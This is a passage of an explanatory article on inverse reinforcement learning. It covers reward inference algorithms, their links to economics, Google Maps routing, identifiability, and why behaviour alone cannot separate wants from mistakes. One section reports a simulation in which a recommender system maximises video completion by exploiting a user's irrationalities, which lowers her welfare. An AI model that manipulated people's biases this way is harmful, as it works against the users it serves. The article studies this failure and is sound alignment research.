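# Inferring human preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, and how much of the inference can be left to the AI

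## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants, whether the agent is a driver, a honeybee or a shopper. A computer program takes a record of the behaviour and searches for a scheme of rewards that would explain it. Researchers, mostly in robotics and machine learning, also use the name for the methods they have built to solve the problem. People who work on AI safety would like to use IRL to help AI systems do what people want. Nobody can write down what people want, but people show at least some of it in how they act.

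Writing down a reward function is difficult even for tasks much simpler than capturing human values. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh described getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. The programmers had told the cars to avoid moving objects, which included a blowing bag. Even a robot that only has to push a peg into a hole, working from camera pixels, needs a non-trivial reward function, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, and most real tasks are far harder.

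People can often demonstrate what they want more easily than they can state it. Parr (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Very few of the many people who can ride one could answer. Demonstrations can also be easy to collect, since a carmaker can gather them from its customers' ordinary driving. Parr notes that the approach is less obviously useful in a field like finance, where costs and rewards are already measured in money.

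### The forward problem and the inverse one

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. For example, Alice passes a bakery every evening on her way home. A *state* $s$ is everything about her situation that affects what can happen next, including whether the shop is open, whether she has money, and whether she ate cake yesterday. An *action* $a$ is something she can do there, such as buying a slice or walking on. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

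The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives each situation and action a number for how much she wants it. Rewards come at different times, so the model also needs *discounting*: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets IRL beside its older cousin in economics, define the value of a policy as the discounted total it brings in on average. In the notation used here,

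$$V^{\pi}_R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

Whether Alice should buy a slice of cake can depend on $\gamma$. Suppose the cake is worth 3 to her that night, but she loses 0.5 on each of the next ten evenings because she sleeps badly. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the ten bad evenings add up to a loss of about 3.8, so buying the cake leaves her about 0.8 worse off. With $\gamma = 0.8$, they add up to about 1.8, so she should buy it.

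*Regret* measures what a policy costs compared with the best one available for the true reward function:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s).$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the effects of successive slices add up, Alice's best policy is never to buy. Buying on 80% of evenings then has a regret of about 13, because she loses 0.65 per evening on average and infinitely many discounted evenings count as much as 20 undiscounted ones.

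Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for a policy with high value, typically by trial and error. This works well for chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that played against themselves with this reward came to beat the best humans. IRL instead infers a reward function from a policy, or more realistically from a finite record of states and actions, usually with the transition probabilities also given. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

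Real people forget, dither and give in, so their behaviour isn't always optimal. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns $R$ into the person's policy $\pi$. This gives $\pi = p(R)$. Ng and Russell's definition fixes $p$ in advance as a perfect maximiser. Every other method must also fix $p$ or learn it, because the learner sees only $\pi$ and the equation has two unknowns.

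### Why not just copy the behaviour

Imitating someone's recorded behaviour is simpler than inferring a reward function from it. Given enough pairs of states and actions, a program can learn to predict what the person does in each state and then do the same. Rawat and Rust note that this doesn't require assuming that the person acts optimally. This is a serious advantage, because most of the trouble with IRL starts with that assumption. Inferring a reward function is therefore only worthwhile if it provides something that imitation doesn't.

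Learning what a person wants, rather than copying what she does, helps mainly when circumstances change. If Alice's bakery moves two doors down, a program that has copied her route will still go to the old address, while one that has learned that she wants cake can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi (2018) write in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

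Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data show almost nothing about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars under the existing tax, then computed how the same consumers would respond to other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce CO2 emissions. Imitating past purchases could not have produced that forecast, but it also would not have required the assumption that Danish buyers chose their cars sensibly.

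The approach also works at scale, at least for simple preferences. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world application of IRL.

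A second argument for the reward function is that it is compact. A policy has to specify an action for every state, but a few reward values for cake, money and sleep might be enough to generate the whole policy. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) present it as a presupposition that rewards are the most succinct and transferable description of a task. "Presupposition" seems the right word, because the claim is plausible for parking a car but nobody has shown that it holds for everything a person cares about.

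Inferring the reward function could also let a program do better than the demonstrator. A program that copies Alice copies her slips too. One that knew her reward function could plan without them, and where she has a regret of 13 it could in principle have none. Much of the IRL literature promises less than this. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, but acknowledges that the algorithm may never recover that function. That is good enough for teaching a machine to drive. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes apprenticeship learning from preference elicitation, where the goal is to know the rewards themselves. Anyone who wants an AI to learn human values is doing preference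 elicitation, so good performance isn't enough, since a program can drive well with a wrong estimate of what the driver wants.

### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states, an approach later called revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that the approach was highly influential but that economists have largely declined to adopt it; the psychological reading, on which a preference is a mental evaluation, now appears to dominate. If Alice's preferences simply are her choices, she cannot choose against them, and her remark that she wants to stop buying cake is irrelevant. People can be mistaken about what they want, or fail to act on it, only if their preferences exist apart from their choices.

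Control engineers also studied the inverse problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy, asked which criterion or criteria would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory: given a control law, find all performance indices for which it is optimal. Both formulations allow more than one answer.

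Engineers soon applied the question to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what criteria, if any, a human operator is optimising. Part of their motive would be familiar to Sadigh. Designers had to define good performance mathematically, could do so only imperfectly, and often tried one definition after another until the result looked right, so the real criterion was the designer's judgement. Obermayer and Muckler's data on human operators were inconclusive. They also noticed that a suitable choice of loss function makes *any* control system optimal, even an unstable one. To deal with this, they proposed ruling out beforehand the definitions of optimality that control engineers would universally reject as undesirable or impractical. This restriction came from their knowledge, as engineers, of what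 a good control system looks like, and not from the data.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem to machine learning, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it two years later. They wanted to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system, such as a foraging bee or a singing bird, is optimising. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy, so they needed extra rules to choose among them.

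Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later proposed a much broader use for the method. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) put online, he described robots whose only objective is to realise human values, which start out uncertain what those values are, and for which human behaviour is the best source of information. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people cannot necessarily articulate their values and needs, so they must design machines that respond to those values "whatever they are". Someone can ignore a route planner whose slightly wrong reward function sends them over a hill, but it would be much harder to avoid the effects of a capable system acting on a wrong account of everything people care about.

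### From wants to actions, and the trouble with Alice

An observer knows only that Alice passes the bakery every evening, buys cake on 80% of evenings, and says she wants to stop.

A perfect maximiser cannot account even for the 80%. As Rawat and Rust explain, the best policy in a Markov decision process generally picks one action in each state, so if her evenings are all alike she should buy every time or never. Learners need a planner with some give in it. The standard choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

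$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing as well as possible from then on. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At $\beta = 0$, the values make no difference, and Alice is equally likely to take either option at the bakery door. As $\beta$ grows, she takes the better option more consistently, and in the limit she is a perfect maximiser again.

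With two options, the formula is easy to invert. Alice buys cake 80% of the time, four times as often as she walks on, so $\beta$ times the difference in value must equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Her choices determine only this product, so buying is worth 1.39 units more than walking on if $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.14 more if $\beta$ is 10. For any positive $\beta$, though, the learner concludes that buying is better for Alice than not buying, because the model cannot represent a person who makes the same mistake most of the time.

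Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In their version, Alice always picks the best option, but the value of each option to her changes slightly at random every evening, perhaps because she had a bad day at work, and the observer can't see these changes. If the changes follow an extreme value distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices. The evenings when she walks on can therefore be interpreted either as slips or as evenings when she didn't want cake, and the probabilities are the same under both interpretations.

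Alice's behavior has more possible explanations than that. She may just like cake, in which case her planner is sound, she doesn't really mean it when she talks about stopping, and a helpful assistant would have a slice waiting for her. She may instead be weak-willed. Her reward function values the next ten evenings more than the cake, but her planner fails when she smells the shop, so the assistant should suggest another way home. She may also be wrong about the effects. If she believes that a slice lowers her reward by 0.1 an evening when it really lowers it by 0.5, buying looks worthwhile to her, and the assistant should tell her the actual effect.

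All of these explanations fit the same record of evenings. Her remark about stopping is also behaviour, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it against her eating the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the problem is general, and that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations will solve it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong proposes that people should build the right assumptions, definitions and methods into the AI, which would then do most of the inferring itself.

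## How a reward function is computed from behaviour

The main IRL algorithms differ mostly in the planner they assume, which ranges from a perfect maximiser to someone who makes random slips. Even if Alice chooses the way the algorithm assumes, her behaviour leaves much of her reward function undetermined.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's method takes a complete policy as its input, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central result for rewards that depend only on the state. Write $R$ as a list with one number per state, $T_a$ for the table of transition probabilities when the person always takes action $a$, and $T_\pi$ for the same table under the policy she actually follows. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every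 action $a$,

$$(T_\pi-T_a)(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0.$$

The term $(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists how much each state is worth to her if she keeps following her usual policy. The bracket in front of it compares where her usual action takes her with where $a$ would take her. The inequality therefore means that she could never gain by taking $a$ once and then returning to her usual policy.

These conditions are linear in the unknown rewards, so a computer can handle them easily, but they rule out very little. Suppose Alice buys cake every evening, and the only two states are evenings with cake and evenings without. All the inequalities then reduce to $R(\text{cake})\ge R(\text{no cake})$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1000 and 999, or 0 and 0. The all-zero reward function satisfies the conditions for every policy in every environment, because it makes all policies equally good.

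Ng and Russell score each reward function that passes by how much better the observed action is than the next-best action, added up over the states. They subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards, which favours functions with few non-zero rewards, and choose the function with the highest score. They also cap the rewards, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, Alice's come out as 1 for cake and −1 for no cake when $\lambda$ is below 2, and both come out as zero when $\lambda$ is above 2, but her behaviour gives the programmer no reason to prefer one $\lambda$ to another.

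The margin rule also handles imperfect human behaviour poorly. Rawat and Rust report an objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods require the demonstration to score clearly higher than every alternative. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the programmer's description of the situation always leaves out something the person cared about.

### Matching totals instead of finding the reward

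Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method settles for less. The programmer describes each situation by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as whether there is cake and how well Alice slept, and assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The value of any policy is then the same weighted sum of its *feature counts*, meaning the discounted total of each feature that the policy brings in on average:

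$$V^\pi=\theta\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If a program's feature counts equal Alice's, it does exactly as well as she does by her own reward function, whatever the weights are. To match her counts, the algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which Alice outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, works out the best policy for those weights, and adds it to its collection. It stops when no choice of weights lets her outscore them all by a noticeable margin. The output is one of the collected policies or a mixture of them.

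With $\gamma$ at 0.95, buying on 80% of evenings gives Alice 16 discounted slices out of a possible 20. A robot shopper could match this on average by buying with an 80% chance each evening. It could also draw lots once, on the first day, to decide whether to buy every evening (with probability 80%) or never (with probability 20%). If slices are the only feature, both robots do as well as Alice by her own standards, although the second behaves nothing like her.

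A perfect maximiser would mix buying cake and walking on only if the weight on cake were zero. So a learner that assumes perfect maximisation has to infer that a woman doesn't care about cake even though she buys it four evenings out of five.

### Allowing for slips

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, from 2007, assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and returns a probability for every reward function instead of picking one. The programmer supplies a prior $P(R)$, which is how plausible each reward function seemed before anyone watched the person. The record of behaviour $D$ then updates it:

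$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_t\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q_R(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q_R(s_t,a')\big)}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the observer has seen Alice buy cake on 8 evenings out of 10. Let $\Delta$ be the value of buying minus the value of walking on. As the earlier calculation showed, a $\Delta$ of 1.39 fits this 80% rate. The record is about 6.9 times as likely if $\Delta$ is 1.39 as if it is zero, so an observer who began with even odds between the two values should now give 1.39 a probability of 87%. If Alice buys cake on 80 evenings out of 100, the ratio is over 200 million and the starting odds hardly matter.

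With $\beta$ at 2, the gap would be 0.69. Whichever figure is right, $\Delta$ includes everything that follows from buying a slice, so it isn't yet a reward for the cake itself. If each slice also brings the ten bad evenings, which are worth about −3.8 to Alice, and she knows this, the slice itself must be worth about 5.2 (or 4.5 if $\beta$ is 2). If cake has no effect on her sleep, the slice is worth 1.39. The learner therefore needs a model of what cake does, and of what Alice thinks it does, before it can infer the cake's reward from her choices.

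In realistic problems nobody can list all the reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to the next and spends more time on the probable ones. This is slow, because judging each candidate requires working out how a person with that reward function would plan. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that puts most rewards close to zero. The choice of $\lambda$ is therefore an assumption about how few things people care about.

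A subtler fault is that the method computes its probabilities one decision at a time. Suppose two routes have the same total reward, but one is a motorway with no exits and the other is a road with a junction every hundred metres. Each junction slightly lowers the probability that the model gives to the second route, because the driver could turn off there. The model therefore predicts too much motorway driving, and a learner that uses it will misread drivers who take the other road.

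### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, from 2008, assigns probabilities to whole histories. Many different distributions over histories have the same feature counts as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most spread-out one and so the one that commits the learner to least beyond the data. When actions have certain results, this distribution makes the probability of a history $\tau$ grow exponentially with its total reward:

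$$P_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the history, and $Z(\theta)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal reward now get equal probability, however many junctions they have.

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. If $\bar\phi$ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, the log-likelihood per demonstration and its gradient are

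$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\bar\phi-\ln Z(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\bar\phi-\mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\tau)].$$

The gradient is the observed feature count minus the count that the current weights predict. If people in the demonstrations eat more cake than the model predicts, the weight on cake goes up.

In each round, the algorithm works backwards from the goal to find the policy that the current weights imply, runs that policy forwards to get the expected feature counts, and then adjusts the weights by the gradient times a step size. For a single evening with Alice, a weight of zero on cake implies that she buys it 50% of the time. She buys it 80% of the time, so the gradient is 0.3. With a step size of 4, the weight moves to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.37, and settles at 1.39. The likelihood has no lower local maximum where the search could get stuck, although several sets of weights can share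 the highest likelihood if they predict the same behaviour.

The simple formula can predict badly when outcomes depend on chance. The usual version, given in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), multiplies the exponential of a history's reward by the probabilities of its transitions. Suppose someone chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of nothing. The gamble's average reward is only 0.1. But $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so the winning history gets most of the weight even after multiplying by 1%, and the model predicts that people take the gamble about 99% of the time. A learner using this model would therefore interpret ordinary caution as evidence of unusual preferences.

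In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues fixed this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices and not the randomness in the world, an approach known as maximum *causal* entropy. It predicts that people take the gamble 29% of the time if $\beta$ is 1. The choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form again, but with a different $Q$:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')\big).$$

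In Ramachandran and Amir's model, Alice plans each evening as though she will choose perfectly from the next day on, but she makes mistakes then too. In the causal entropy model, her plans account for how much her later choices will vary.

The classic algorithm needs a list of all the states and full knowledge of the transitions. Later versions use neural networks instead of hand-picked features and estimate the expected counts from samples, which lets roboticists apply the method to continuous movement.

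### The same equations in economics

Economists developed most of these methods first. In 1973, Daniel McFadden derived the Boltzmann formula for one-off choices by assuming hidden changes in what people want. John Rust extended this approach to sequences of choices in 1987, and the resulting field is called *dynamic discrete choice*. If the hidden changes are independent from one period to the next, the model leads to the same equation for $Q^{\text{soft}}$. Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL nearly isomorphic to this model. Machine learning researchers developed their version more than a decade after Rust's, from a different starting point.

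The methods of calculation are also similar. Rust's original algorithm searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the person's planning problem in an inner loop for each candidate. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the planning problem repeatedly. The economist estimates from the data how often people choose each option, then uses those frequencies to work out what each option leads to.

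The two fields disagree about what the randomness means, and the answer can change what is good for the person. Suppose buying cake is worth 1.39 more to Alice than walking on, with everything counted and $\beta$ at 1, and an assistant starts bringing her cake every evening. If she had been skipping cake by mistake, the assistant prevents those mistakes and she gains about 0.28 per evening on average. If she had been skipping it on evenings when she didn't fancy it, she loses about 0.22 per evening on average, because the assistant takes away a choice she was using well.

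### Google Maps

Rawat and Rust's figures for Google Maps come from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023). The states are about 200 million stretches of road, the actions are turns, and each trip is a demonstration. A reward function suits this problem better than a policy because one set of road rewards works for every destination, while a policy needs separate instructions for each. Google can compute the rewards once and then use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

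The size of the model and the number of trips are both right, but the 16–24% improvement combines separate results for cars and two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues count a route as correct only if it matches the driver's actual route perfectly. Choosing the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips worldwide. Google's existing formula, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%, and the IRL system matched 49.6%. The 16% is the relative gain over Google's formula, which is just under seven percentage points. The 24% is for mopeds and scooters. There was no worldwide data for these, so the figure appears to come from the nine cities where Barnes and colleagues tested their methods. Compared with the next-best IRL method, the gain was only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Most of the benefit came from using IRL with a very large number of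 parameters, and little from the particular algorithm.

That algorithm is interesting mainly for its planner, which assumes that a driver weighs up all the possible routes for the next few turns and just follows the best one after that. Setting the number of turns to zero gives a margin method, one gives the Bayesian method, and infinity gives maximum entropy. Ten turns gave the most accurate routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this may be because people really do think ahead carefully for a while and approximate the rest. That is a reasonable guess, but they chose ten because it predicted routes well, and a planner can do that without resembling how drivers think.

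The learned rewards aren't all preferences either. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual pieces of road. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a good road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. That reward made up for a map error the system had no way to correct, and didn't reflect a preference for the gated stretch. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, some of whom were presumably following Google's own directions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they filtered out poor demonstrations, some of the rewards won't reflect what users really want. This does little harm when the rewards are used to choose a route.

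### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

This ambiguity does more harm if the goal is to know what people want, though some of it is trivial. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes what a perfect maximiser does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which come from subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3.

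Noise in Alice's choices helps determine the scale of her rewards. If she errs in a known way, her choices show how much better one option is than another, whereas perfect choices would show only which is best. If $\beta$ is known, doubling all her rewards would make her choices visibly more consistent, so they determine the scale, though not the additive constant.

*Potential shaping* is a much larger source of ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it for rewards that may also depend on the state $s'$ where an action leads. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where everything ends, and set

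$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be 10 inside the bakery and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma$ at 0.95. Walking into the shop now brings Alice an extra 9.5. Walking out one step later subtracts 10, or 9.5 after discounting to the moment she entered. The two cancel, so she behaves as before. An observer can conclude that she loves being in the shop and hates leaving it, or that she has no feelings about either. Over any history the additions cancel in the same way, except for $-\Phi$ of the state she started in, which she can't change. Noise in her choices doesn't help the observer decide between these explanations, because shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

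Cao and colleagues work out the full extent of the ambiguity for someone who follows the causal entropy model. For any numbers $v(s)$ at all, one for each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes $v(s)$ the value of each state:

$$R(s,a)=\frac1\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which is $n$ too few to determine the rewards.

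Suppose that Alice's state is whether she had cake yesterday, and that she buys cake on 80% of evenings in either state. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the immediate reward of buying, relative to walking on, as $1.39-0.95\,(v_{\text{cake}}-v_{\text{none}})$, where the two $v$'s are the values of an evening that follows cake and of one that doesn't. If having eaten cake lowers the next evening's value by 4, the slice itself is worth 5.2 more than no slice, so she loves the taste but feels worse afterwards. If it raises that value by 2, the slice is worth −0.5, so she dislikes eating it and does it for the after-effects. We can also set every $v$ to zero, so that nothing beyond tonight matters to her. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of how often she takes it, and a reward computed this way fits any behaviour perfectly.

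Economists usually settle this by assuming the reward of one action in every state, so that the formula has no more unknowns than the data can determine. If walking past the bakery is worth 0 to Alice whatever she ate yesterday, then the two $v$'s must be equal and the slice must be worth 1.39. But this rules out the possibility that eating cake yesterday makes tonight worse for her. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", since the model fits past behaviour perfectly even when they are wrong. Some are easier to accept than others. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction online, Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who quits a story gets nothing more from it, which seems fair.

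How much this matters depends on the task. Skalse and colleagues propose that the data are good enough for a task if all the reward functions that would produce those data lead to the same answer. By this standard, Alice's record is good enough to predict what she will do tomorrow on the same street, but not to tell whether she likes the taste of cake.

It may also fail when the street changes, and the main reason for learning rewards was to transfer them to new circumstances. Suppose a learner has picked the reward function under which Alice loves being in the shop, and has stored it by state and action, so that pushing the door is worth 9.5. Then the shop closes early. Pushing the door now leaves Alice on the pavement, but the learner still assigns 9.5 to each push, so it predicts that she will keep pushing. If the learner had stored the reward by where the action leads, as in the shaping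 formula, pushing the door would no longer have earned the extra 9.5 once it stopped leading into the shop.

Fu and colleagues developed adversarial IRL in 2018 to separate the reward from the shaping by learning a function for each. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with a related imitation method failed completely, while one with the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new way to crawl. The proof that the separation works covers only environments without chance and rewards that don't depend on the action. Alice's reward depends on whether she buys the cake, so the proof doesn't cover it.

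### Watching the same person in several environments

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity about scale and constants *representational*. They include the all-zero reward function in this category, because no amount of observation can exclude it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the environment never puts the person in a position where two different reward functions would lead her to act differently. A new environment can put her in such a position.

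In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new route shows that y has some value. In another layout, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how much it values y relative to x.

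An experimenter who could choose the transitions would need few environments. Amin and Singh first pair up the states and let the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time. Ten such experiments are enough for about a thousand states. The same procedure finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches from one choice to the other give the reward of that state on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experimenter can search for these odds in all the states at once. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

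Inferring rewards from behaviour in a single environment can produce large errors. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They applied Ng and Russell's rule to 100 mazes with ten settings of $\lambda$. Even with the best combination, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by an average of more than 5, or half the largest reward.

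Amin and Singh's agents are perfect maximisers whose rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that for the causal entropy model, with rewards that also depend on the action, a person's policies in two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. They do so if the transitions differ sufficiently between the environments, or if the person discounts the future differently in each. For Alice, the useful experiment is to offer a cake that tastes the same but has no effect on the next day. She would buy it on 99% of evenings if she loves the taste, but on 37% if she eats cake only for its after-effects. The observer would learn nothing from adding a second bakery across the road, because buying there has the same consequences.

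*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that chooses which environments to see demonstrations in. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then always picks the one that would reveal most about the parts it is still unsure of. It measures this by how sharply the person's best policy would respond to a small change in the rewards. If the policy wouldn't respond at all, as with potential shaping or with rewards in places the person can't reach, more demonstrations in that environment won't help. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on the learned rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing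 methods.

This setting suits robotics, where a laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction but an expert's time is expensive. It is harder to see how anyone could vary most of a person's life in the same way. An experimenter can swap Alice's cake but can't give her a different childhood or career. The inference also depends on the person understanding each new environment and having the same reward function in all of them.

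Villin and colleagues also assume that the rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that the expert acts optimally apart from the usual noise, and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the last two assumptions fail, their guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This is more reassuring for a skilled operator with a robot arm than for Alice, who says she does the wrong thing on most evenings.

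## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Alice's case would remain unresolved even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined giving a computer unlimited processing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because the computer has unlimited data and time, but he thought it was still far from solved.

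To help Alice do better than she does on her own, the computer has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Models are usually tested on how accurately they predict, but that test can't identify her mistakes, because the rival explanations of her cake-buying all predict the same purchases. Christiano therefore considers the model of mistakes "the main affair" rather than a refinement to add later. He accepts that a simple model of mistakes works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

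Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what can happen when a system predicts people well but isn't designed to give them what they want. Every day, a recommender system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Each video has five features that appeal to her preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the video and her irrationalities, she watches to the end with probability $e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$. When a system with complete information about her picked the video she was most likely to finish, she finished it about 77% of the time, and her average reward was about −2.4, where 0 is what she would have got from doing something else. When a system picked the video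 she would like best, she finished it only 46% of the time, but her average reward was about +3.

The two distances enter the formula in the same way, so someone who saw only the viewing records could never work out which five features were the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong knew which five they were because they wrote the simulation.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* states the problem mathematically. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, like Christiano, that the learner already knows the person's full policy $\pi$. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy picks the same action every time in a given state, so from here on Alice buys cake every evening. The learner must *decompose* her policy, which means finding a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Any pair that satisfies this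 equation is *compatible* with the policy.

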